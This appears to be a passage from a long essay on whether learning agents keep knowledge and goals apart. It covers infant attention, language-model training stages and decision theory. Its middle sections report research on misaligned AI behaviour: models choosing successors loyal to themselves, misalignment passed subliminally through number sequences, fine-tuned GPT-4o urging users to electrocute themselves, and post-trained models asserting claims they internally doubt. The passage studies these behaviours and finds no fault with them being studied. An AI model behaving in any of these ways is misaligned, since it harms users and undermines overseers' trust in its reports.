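In the April 2023 exchange, one commenter suggested that evolution gives people many of their instructions by directing their attention. The commenter said that babies stare at faces at a week old, before they have much practical need to track them, because a detailed model of other people will be valuable later. Young children everywhere are also curious about animals, the commenter added. Millidge agreed that evolution builds in biases of this kind, but thought they mainly speed up learning and make up for a lack of early data. He argued that faces are natural abstractions, so a purely predictive learner would discover them anyway.

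The argument from structure supports Millidge's view that a baby would form the concept of a face. Faces are common and regular, and what a face does helps predict what happens next. Vision networks also learn to recognise faces without being designed to focus on people, although the people who made the photo collections they learn from already favoured faces.

A bias toward looking at faces could affect how much a baby learns about them, and how soon. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of looking at faces to become good at telling people apart. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day and looks at faces for 30% of that time would get there in 11 months. At 3%, it would take more than nine years. Given unlimited time and capacity, the two babies would end up with the same model, and the bias would only have affected the speed, as Millidge says. But a child who couldn't tell people apart until the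 age of nine would have missed a lot that depends on that ability, and a brain with limited capacity might have used it for something else.

The argument from competence helps explain why adults know so much about faces. Most of what people want involves other people, so anyone good at achieving a wide range of human goals has to understand other people. The argument is no reason to expect a cat, or a machine whose goals never involve faces, to know as much about them.

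Evolution's influence also makes it less clear whose goals a model would have to be independent of. A week-old baby's model of faces doesn't depend on anything the baby currently wants, but on the commenter's account, the baby attends to faces because of what its ancestors needed as adults. A city child who can name thirty animals and will rarely meet any of them may attend to animals for the same reason. Evolution would then have shaped children's attention to prepare them for the goals their ancestors had as adults, much as a designer might choose what an agent explores with a rough idea of its later tasks.

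Evolution can steer attention in this way without supplying the knowledge itself. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will represent faces, so Byrnes suspects that the superior colliculus detects faces using signals from the eyes that bypass the cortex. A crude detector would be enough to turn the baby's head, and the cortex could then learn the details by prediction.

Babies may not need a special detector for everything they prefer. In another online discussion, a commenter argued that a reward for learning progress would fully explain why human babies prefer speech and young birds prefer birdsong. It could explain some of the difference, since each grows up surrounded by its own species. But if a baby and a nestling heard the same sounds and still preferred different ones, something besides this reward would have to explain the difference, such as how their brains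 were built or who was feeding them.

Infants seem to start with some knowledge as well as preferences. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues from research with infants, adults and other animals that six systems of core knowledge appear early, each specialised for its own subject. If so, agreement between human adults is weak evidence that every predictor would reach the same model, because people start with some of the same knowledge and learn about the same world.

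The commenter who wrote about faces also thought an uneven model could affect behaviour even when a person has no strong feelings about their options. Someone might understand some courses of action so much better than others that the others never occur to them. Millidge agreed that people often act without fully evaluating their options, for example out of habit. Someone who learned early to understand people much better than machines may then keep asking people for help with problems, and learn even more about people while learning little about machines.

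## Do language models keep knowledge and goals apart?

A baby's bias towards faces affects what it learns because the baby can turn its head to look at them. A language model has no such control over its input during most of its training. It receives text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This is the loss Zhu describes, with the next token as the observation, so rule independence holds. But people wrote the text for their own purposes, and developers chose which text to use.

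### Who chooses the text?

Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which can continue any passage. Some developers add midtraining on a smaller collection picked for its quality or subject. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What selects it | Goal in the loss? |
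|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code | Writers, then curators | No |
| Midtraining | Smaller, often synthetic collections | Developers | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | Developers, or other models | No |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Whoever compares the answers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers | The model and its reward | Yes |

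Curators' goals can be quite specific. The web text used in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came from a collection its makers had tuned heavily to raise scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Language models now do some of the selecting too. They write training text, filter pretraining collections and judge other models' answers (Feng, Springer and colleagues, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

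Goals also enter text in a more basic way. When a cat pushes a door, the door's response doesn't depend on what the cat wants. But a writer chose every token of a story, and the characters usually want something too. To predict text well, a model has to infer from the passage so far, h, what goal, g, lies behind it. The best prediction for the next token, w, is an average over the possible goals:

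p(w | h) = Σ P(g | h) π(w | h, g)

P(g | h) is the probability of each goal given the passage, and π(w | h, g) is the probability that someone with that goal would produce the token. The model's knowledge therefore has to cover goals.

Suppose nine in ten cat stories are about hungry cats, which go to the kitchen 90% of the time. The rest are about cold cats, which go there 20% of the time. If a story begins with a cat getting up, the model should assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 to the cat going to the kitchen. Now suppose the story mentions shivering, which appears in 80% of stories about cold cats and 5% of stories about hungry ones. The chance that the cat is cold rises from 10% to 64%, and the probability that it goes to the kitchen falls to 0.45.

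### Can a predictor imitate any goal?

In 2022, a researcher who writes under the name janus argued that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator. A language model can continue a story about a smuggler without wanting to smuggle anything, just as the laws of physics govern people without sharing their aims. janus claimed that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. Better prediction doesn't make the characters more competent, because an accurate model also has to predict what incompetent people do.

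janus added that pretraining gives a model no incentive to make text easier to predict. The model's own outputs play no part in this stage of training, so training can't favour outputs for their consequences.

Janus claims that for any goal g, some passage h can make P(g | h) high. Like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this is a claim about what is possible. It leaves open which character appears when the prompt gives little information. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one answer, the persona selection model, in which a model learns many personas during pretraining, and post-training then brings out one of them as the assistant. This keeps most of janus's picture but makes the starting probabilities of the personas important.

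Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI changes those probabilities. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

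| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models learned by prediction and received the same prompts, so the differences between them came from their training text. Some of these differences remained after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AIs. The latter's average score on seven tests of ability was only about four percentage points lower.

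After post-training, however, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, so the models didn't simply imitate the behaviour described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. They trained each model only once, used no reinforcement learning, and measured choices between two written options, which may not predict what a more capable model would do.

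### Knowing a goal and following it

A model can know all about a goal without pursuing it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The AI can follow a Charter, whose rules about fairness never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice.

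When the two motives conflicted, this model followed the Charter 90% of the time. A model that had read about profit-seeking AIs chose profit 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so the documents determined which motive each model learned from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the Charter. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still knew the clauses about as well as before and was about as likely to say it preferred rules to profit. Its motive had changed while its knowledge of the Charter stayed about the same, which is the kind of separation Millidge had in mind. The result also means that a model's description of its own goals can be a poor guide to what it will do.

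Most of these results come from one invented world and a single training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also describe mixed evidence from other work in 2026. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about an AI's constitution improved its behaviour even after reinforcement learning, but Korbak and colleagues found that such effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason.

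### A preference hidden in numbers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model can pick up a goal from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and trained a student model to predict them. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

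The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that expressed a love of cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change every parameter, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a rank-1 adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction.

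Limited capacity may explain this. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces, so the student can predict them better by becoming more like the teacher. A student with many free parameters can learn the pattern in the numbers without acquiring the preference. For a student with only a rank-1 adapter, the simplest adjustment may be one that also produces the preference. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports part of this account. It biased a teacher by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity, and found part of the same direction in the student.

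Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained every parameter. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at intermediate ranks to learning rates that didn't suit every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. They also found that training every parameter can pass on the preference, but only with far more data.

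Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the preference can depend on the prompt. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they later asked for its favourite animal with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. When the prompt correctly identified it as Qwen, 0.9% did. In this experiment, the student had learned to behave like a wolf-lover only in the ChatGPT role. The prompt affected which preference it showed, much as the shivering in the story made one goal more likely than another.

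The preference passes most reliably between models that started from the same base model, so the numbers don't contain a message that any reader could decode. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images, for preferences about both faces and animals. Most of these experiments use harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Steering* cites work in which misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student.

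### From insecure code to harmful advice

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of text can also change its behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

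One explanation comes from the formula for predicting text. People who provide unsafe code without warning are more likely than others to be careless or malicious. A model that learns to produce such code might do so by raising the probability of a malicious persona, which then also affects its answers to other questions. Other researchers attribute the effect to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations are based on different models and data, so no one has been able to test them against each other.

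*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, misaligned results rose by 19.5 points. Training on insecure code seems unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of unrelated facts, though the test can't rule that out. The same paper cites work that found no such increase in misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

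Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no effect, so the content of the answers caused the bad behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. The researchers also warn that many earlier studies used fewer than 50 questions, and that the results depended on which model judged the answers.

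What a model learned earlier also affects how far the misalignment spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues partly predicted a model's later scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training. Further training can hide the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour brought its misaligned answers close to zero on the usual questions. With a prompt that resembled the insecure-code data, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

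### Learning from its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model's goal affects both the learning rule and the data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses in nearly the same form:

Supervised fine-tuning: −E[log π(y | x)], with y from a fixed set of examples

Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y from the model itself

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and A is how much higher the answer's reward was than the average for that prompt. Multiplying by A breaks rule independence, just as it broke when the cat's corrections were weighted by how welcome they were. Data independence fails too, because earlier rewards have shaped the model that now writes the answers. janus's argument about incentives no longer applies, because training now favours outputs for their consequences.

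The goal affects the data even when the prompts never change. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied a common method that compares several answers to each question. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing. With eight answers, each with a chance p of being right, the chance that a question teaches the model something is

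1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The model therefore trains mostly on questions it sometimes gets right, and stops training on those it has mastered.

To see whether this matters, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained new copies of the starting models to predict them, either in their original order or shuffled. In one comparison, on programming problems, the copy trained in the original order ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below the best it had reached on each problem, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled copy. The shuffled copy also solved more problems on the first try, 57.0% compared with 53.2%.

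Both copies saw the same answers, so the difference came entirely from the order. The loss formula averages over the data, so it doesn't capture this effect. In all six comparisons, the original order led to more forgetting, though it gave a better first-try score in two. Mixing in earlier successes reduced the forgetting every time.

### How much knowledge survives?

Reinforcement learning can still leave most of a model's knowledge in place. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They used reinforcement learning for some copies and supervised fine-tuning for others, with dozens of settings, and tested unrelated abilities before and after training. Performance on these unrelated tests hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the model at its new task, whereas the same improvement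 through supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across several tasks and models.

Shenfeld and colleagues think the reason is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model has to indicate whether a handwritten digit is even, and can answer with any even digit if it is. Shown a 4, it answers "4" with a probability of 0.90, "2" with 0.02, other even digits with 0.04 and odd digits with 0.04. Rewarding correct answers removes the odd digits and scales up the rest, so "4" rises to about 0.94. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is only 0.04. Examples that always answered "2" would be just as correct, but learning them would produce a divergence of 3.9.

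In a small network trained on a task like this, divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot, compared with 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers that required the least change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the data moved the model from its earlier behaviour, and a reward in the loss doesn't protect knowledge by itself.

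Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that reinforcement learning changes only a few parameters. They found that the changes looked sparse only because the number format rounded small ones to zero. With a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse and the models performed just as well. They don't know why divergence on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

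In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly afterwards. Average scores can hide these losses, since a model that learns about one president and forgets another may score the same overall. Across almost 30 combinations of models and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worse for culture and general knowledge, while performance on mathematics and logic often improved.

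Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they saw similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement learning when models were learning to reason. They compared widely used models with different training histories, so other differences between the models could have hidden an effect of the training method. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. One model specialised for code answered a question about a president and then continued with lines of code, which made its answer hard to find.

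### Confidence after post-training

Training for reward can change what a model says it believes even when its knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model knows that the kitchen door opens on three mornings out of four, and has to say whether it opened today. The predictive loss is lowest when the model says "yes" with a probability of 0.75. If it instead earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer and says "yes" with probability q, its expected reward is

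0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

This is highest when q is 1, so the model learns to say "yes" every time. The probability of the word, which was previously a forecast, is now a rule for acting.

Researchers measure this with calibration. If a model is well calibrated, answers it considers 75% likely to be right, for example, are right 75% of the time. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), pretrained models are generally well calibrated when they predict the next token, but post-training makes them much less well calibrated.

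In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training. The base model assigned a probability of at least 95% to 38 wrong answers, while the post-trained model did so for 596. The post-trained model also gave many more correct answers at that confidence level, but the share of answers at that level that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 10.7%.

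Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights and a smaller part to the chat format, but their results suggest a more even split. When they tested three of the models without the chat format, between about half and 85% of the increase in confident errors disappeared. Training is still the cause, because the models learned how to respond to that format during post-training, but much of the overconfidence seems specific to the role of assistant.

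Developers also unintentionally reward overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Prediction does not guarantee calibration either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematics, and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse.

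Some evidence suggests that the underlying information survives. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a finding that the confidence post-trained models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning restored calibration in a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident. This is the result to expect from the door example, though the model may have relearned its calibration from the fine-tuning data.

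*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models' claims with estimates of their internal beliefs, before and after reinforcement learning from human ratings. After training, the models asserted things much more often, especially things they internally rated as unlikely, so their claims matched their beliefs less closely. A user who saw only the claims would reasonably conclude that the model's beliefs had changed.

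### Agents that predict the results of their actions

Language models increasingly act as agents that browse websites and run commands. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains such agents to predict the results of actions they try, such as the page or error message that comes back. This training requires no reward, and it uses the same network that chooses the agent's actions.

Goals still affect which actions the agent learns about. The method uses expert demonstrations as starting points, which helps the agent explore situations far into a task that it might rarely reach alone. But the experts were trying to complete particular tasks, so the agent's world model will be best around the routes they took.

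*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) tested a version of the method without experts. A base model attempted each task four times. The researchers kept the attempt with the highest score and trained the model to predict the results of three actions from it. The loss contained no reward, but the researchers had used reward to select the training data.

Selecting data by outcome can harm a world model more than neglecting part of the world. A hungry cat that rarely visits the cellar has few observations of it, but they are a fair sample. Suppose instead that a door opens 75% of the time. A cat pushes it on four mornings and remembers only the most successful one. The cat will remember the door opening unless it was latched all four times, which has a 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, chance of happening. After many such rounds, the cat would put the chance of getting through at 99.6%.

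Here the goal has distorted P(o | h, a) as well as the share of the data that comes from each action. More experience wouldn't correct the estimate, even if the model could represent the true probabilities. The risk is smaller when an action always has the same result, as many computer commands do. When results vary, the agent also has to learn from its failed attempts. Assran and colleagues kept failed attempts in the data when they trained their robot's world model.

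## Can beliefs and goals be told apart even in principle?

A cat that pushes at the kitchen door every morning may think the door will probably open, or it may want its breakfast so much that even a small chance is worth the effort. The earlier examples specified each cat's world model and goal. But if many combinations of beliefs and goals explain an agent's behaviour equally well, it may be unclear what counts as the model and what counts as the goal.

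### Two people who make the same choices

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to them if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 9 if it stays dry. The expected utility, the average of these values weighted by probability, is 5 with the umbrella and 4.5 without it, so they take it.

A second person thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but values everything that happens in the rain half as much as the first person does. Their expected utility is (2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × 4) = 3.33 with the umbrella and (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 9) = 3 without it. Both figures are two-thirds of the first person's. The same ratio would hold for any other option, such as wearing a raincoat or staying in bed, so the two people rank all their options in the same order.

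Jessica Taylor, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proves this for doubling the weight of any set of possible worlds, and the proof works for other factors too. Multiply the probability of each state of the world, w, by a positive number k(w), and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Then divide the utility of everything that happens in that state by k(w). For every action a,

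Σ P′(w) U′(a, w) = (1/Z) Σ P(w) U(a, w)

In the umbrella example, k is 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, so Z is 1.5.

This only works if utility can depend on the state of the world as well as on what the person gets. Suppose both people can choose between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it stays dry. The first person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values £10 the same in either, so they are indifferent between the tickets. The second person thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but values £10 half as much when it rains, so they are indifferent too. An observer who assumed that the weather doesn't affect how much either person values £10 would conclude that both put the chance of rain at 1/2. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of decision theory uses tests of this kind to work out people's probabilities. The tests depend on the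 assumption that the prize is worth the same to a person in every state, which choices alone can't confirm.

### Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in the 1960s that leaves even more room for trading beliefs against values. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the theory assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. The swimmer might get cramp, for example, and a swimmer with cramp might drown. Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided further like this, so no outcome has a value that is independent of beliefs.

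Bolker proved that if probabilities p and utilities U fit someone's preferences, so do

p′ = p(cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

for any constants that keep the new probabilities positive and adding up to 1, as long as ad − bc is greater than 0. The change in a proposition's probability now depends on how good the proposition is. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, derive a similar result from the fact that expected utility is a sum of products, in which probability and utility play symmetrical roles.

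Suppose the first person is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 0.05 gives these results:

| What happens | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 25% | 6 | 31.25% | 4.80 |
| Umbrella, dry | 25% | 4 | 21.25% | 4.71 |
| No umbrella, rain | 25% | 0 | 1.25% | 0 |
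| No umbrella, dry | 25% | 9 | 46.25% | 4.86 |

Someone with the new beliefs thinks there is a 60% chance of rain if they take the umbrella, but only a 3% chance if they leave it at home. They care little about anything except getting soaked. They still prefer taking the umbrella (4.76) to leaving it (4.74), and every other ranking stays the same, because U′ rises whenever U does. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, gives a similar example in which a traveller's choice of path becomes evidence about where the paths lead. Demski finds the correlation strange but accepts it as a consequence of the axioms.

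An obvious objection is that umbrellas don't affect the weather. In causal decision theories, which include Savage's, people deciding what to do ignore correlations that their actions don't cause. Broome accepts that this may be a serious objection to Jeffrey–Bolker as a theory of decision, but he defends Jeffrey–Bolker as a theory of how good it would be if a proposition were true.

Broome also explains that other theories fix probabilities more tightly because in them people rank imaginary gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey–Bolker, people rank only propositions, with the probabilities they already give them. But even in Jeffrey–Bolker, choices fix an agent's probabilities if its utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any value of c except 0 would then make some probabilities negative.

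### Forecasts can be scored

All of this assumes that the observer has only the agent's preferences as evidence. One reader of Demski's account preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who justified the rules of probability by conditions on beliefs alone and introduced utility afterwards. Predictive learning also treats beliefs separately, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened.

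If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of 1/2 has an average log loss of 0.693 and a forecast of 2/3 has one of 0.752. A record of 50 wet days in 100 is about 360 times as probable under the first forecast as under the second. The beliefs in the table do even worse. On days when the person leaves the umbrella at home, their forecast of a 3% chance of rain has an average loss of 1.83. Predictive training would correct both sets of altered beliefs, because the loss contains no utilities that could compensate for a wrong probability.

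Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from an agent's choices for a related reason. They chose the agent's goals and assumed it was competent at them, which ruled out a hidden preference for one kind of success over another.

Scoring requires data, though. A cat that never enters the cellar may think there is no food there, or it may think there is plenty but hate the damp. Either explanation fits its staying upstairs, and both beliefs have the same loss on the cat's data. An observer also has to know that something is a forecast before scoring it. An engineer can read p(o | h, a) from a separate world model but not from a cat. Even a language model's probabilities can stop being forecasts, as they did when reward trained a model to always say that the door had opened.

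### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor argues for the obliqueness thesis, the view that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values, though not so much that every mind ends up wanting the same things. Taylor supports it partly with the interchangeability of beliefs and values, but considers this one of the weaker arguments. If all agents' beliefs converged as they became more intelligent while their values stayed where they started, an observer could tell beliefs from values by watching what changed, but Taylor argues that minds generally don't divide into two such parts.

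This contradicts a strong form of the orthogonality thesis that Yudkowsky describes, according to which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no complication beyond the difficulty of computing how to achieve that goal. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible.

One of Taylor's arguments starts from the premise that no agent has enough computing power to calculate expected utility exactly in a complicated world, so simple agents may have inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. A more intelligent agent would probably notice this and revise its preferences. But becoming consistent does not determine what an agent wants, and Taylor accepts that a machine that wants only paperclips could be consistent.

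Taylor's argument about changing concepts matters more for world models. An agent usually has to define its goals using the concepts in its model. Suppose a cat wants to be in the warm room, then learns that the warmth comes from a patch of sun that moves around the house. Its goal could now mean staying in that room, following the sun or getting warm in any way it can, and the observations that improved its model don't determine which.

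Taylor doubts there is a satisfactory general way to translate old values into new concepts, because a better theory often does more than add detail to the old one. A designer could look for the translation that distorts the old concepts least, but Taylor thinks choosing how to measure distortion would itself be a matter of preference. Another researcher replied that not having found a solution so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

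In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski instead follows Jeffrey and Bolker in having the agent estimate how good each event it can think about would be, without first assigning a utility to every complete physical description of the universe. Suppose pushing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pushing it is worth −10. No program can always calculate the utility of an endless future, because it might search forever for the day of the push. But the agent can estimate the chance that it will ever push the button, and update that estimate daily.

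According to a critical review, the proposal is right that changing concepts are a real problem, but it only hints at a solution. A full solution would need a language for describing events and a rule for updating the estimates. The proposal would also make goals harder to replace, because each estimate mixes what the agent expects with what it wants, as do the Q-values of an agent that learns only from reward.

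Taylor also considers logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the chosen axioms can neither prove nor refute them. The procedure can settle on any probability for these statements, so beliefs about them resemble values in that respect. But the probabilities also shift as the procedure makes them consistent with one another, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable.

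A critic of this argument pointed out that the strong orthogonality thesis already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute. This exception covers any goal for which the best strategy depends on an undecidable question. Another reader argued that any coherent goal an agent can state in concepts that closely match reality should be compatible with any level of intelligence.

Taylor uses one of Yudkowsky's own illustrations to argue against the strong thesis. In the story of the alien who pays for paperclips, a strange belief about payment stands in for a strange desire, so the story relies on beliefs and values being interchangeable. Taylor adds that people would revise such a belief as they learned more about aliens, and change their plans accordingly. But this suggests a way to tell beliefs and values apart. People who made paperclips for payment would stop if they had evidence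 that the alien was lying, while a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would keep making them.

If Taylor is right about concepts, an agent's goals depend on its world model even when the model's learning rule contains no goal. An engineer who gave the cat more data about the house might then unintentionally change what the cat wanted.

### Caring and the division of possibilities

A planner also has to divide the world into situations and actions. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), Sara Aronowitz, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that this division can be part of what someone values. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But she still starts planning lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy,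 and this can lead to a different meal than starting by asking whether she wants something spicy.

Sometimes such a division only reflects a goal. Suppose a designer builds three robots for the same hedge mazes. One trims the hedges, another finds the way out and another clears the paths. The trimmer needs to represent the hedges' height, the navigator needs only a floor plan and the path-clearer needs the weight of each obstacle. An observer who saw only these representations could guess which robot had which job. In such cases, a designer can choose the simplification c with the highest value of

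U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of acting on the best plan made with c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it.

Aronowitz argues that people's divisions can't come only from their current goals. French speakers, for example, tend to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, while German speakers tend to use a single verb for the whole movement. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French speakers watching videos were also more likely to mark a change of direction as the start of a new event. Masha's division comes from a religion she has left. Aronowitz considers such divisions part of valuing because they still affect decisions and carry information about values that current goals don't explain. However, there is little evidence for lasting effects of old values, and Aronowitz found no experiments that tested for them directly.

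Another example is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes. He knows that a visible coating matters more, but doesn't think to consider coatings when he plans. Suppose single-pane windows kill an average of 10 birds a year and double-pane windows kill 9, while uncoated windows kill 15 and coated ones kill 4. Hamza chooses double panes and expects 9 deaths a year, but he could have reduced that to 4 by asking about coatings.

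If he forecast only the average for each number of panes, his forecasts would be correct, so scoring them wouldn't reveal the problem. A model that included coatings would score better on a test that compared individual windows. But every model of limited size ignores some differences, and its user's past or present goals may have influenced which ones it ignores.

It is debatable whether Hamza's categories are part of his values. One could say he cares about birds but plans badly. Aronowitz instead calls him ambivalent, which means he could become consistent by changing either his categories or his explicit values. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Zaid picks up his bird-loving brother's way of dividing up the world. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid a reason to care about birds, but isn't sure readers will agree.

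The argument applies only to agents with limited computing power. In Jeffrey's theory, an ideal agent assigns the same value to an act no matter how the agent divides up the possibilities. Replacing a limited agent's reward may leave in place the categories shaped by the old goal, whether or not we call them values.

### When preferences are written as predictions

Active inference is a theory in neuroscience, associated with Karl Friston, in which organisms act to make their observations match a model of the world. It encodes preferences as probabilities. If r(o) is the reward for an observation, the agent's preferred distribution is

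p̃(o) = e^r(o) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose food has a reward of 2 for a cat and no food has a reward of 0. The preferred distribution then gives food a probability of 88%, even if the cat usually finds none.

The logarithm of p̃ is the reward minus a constant. If the cat finds food 90% of the time in the kitchen and 30% of the time in the cellar, its average log p̃ is −0.33 for the kitchen and −1.53 for the cellar. The difference of 1.2 equals the difference in expected reward. As long as the cat uses p̃ only to score its plans, writing its goal as a probability changes only the notation.

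It makes a real difference if the cat also uses p̃ to interpret what it sees. Suppose the cat looks into a dark cellar and glimpses something that is twice as likely if the bowl is empty as if it is full. Starting from the true rate of 30%, the cat should conclude that the chance of food is 18%, but starting from its preferred 88%, it would conclude that the chance is 79%. This would be wishful thinking, and it would break rule independence if the cat then learned from that conclusion.

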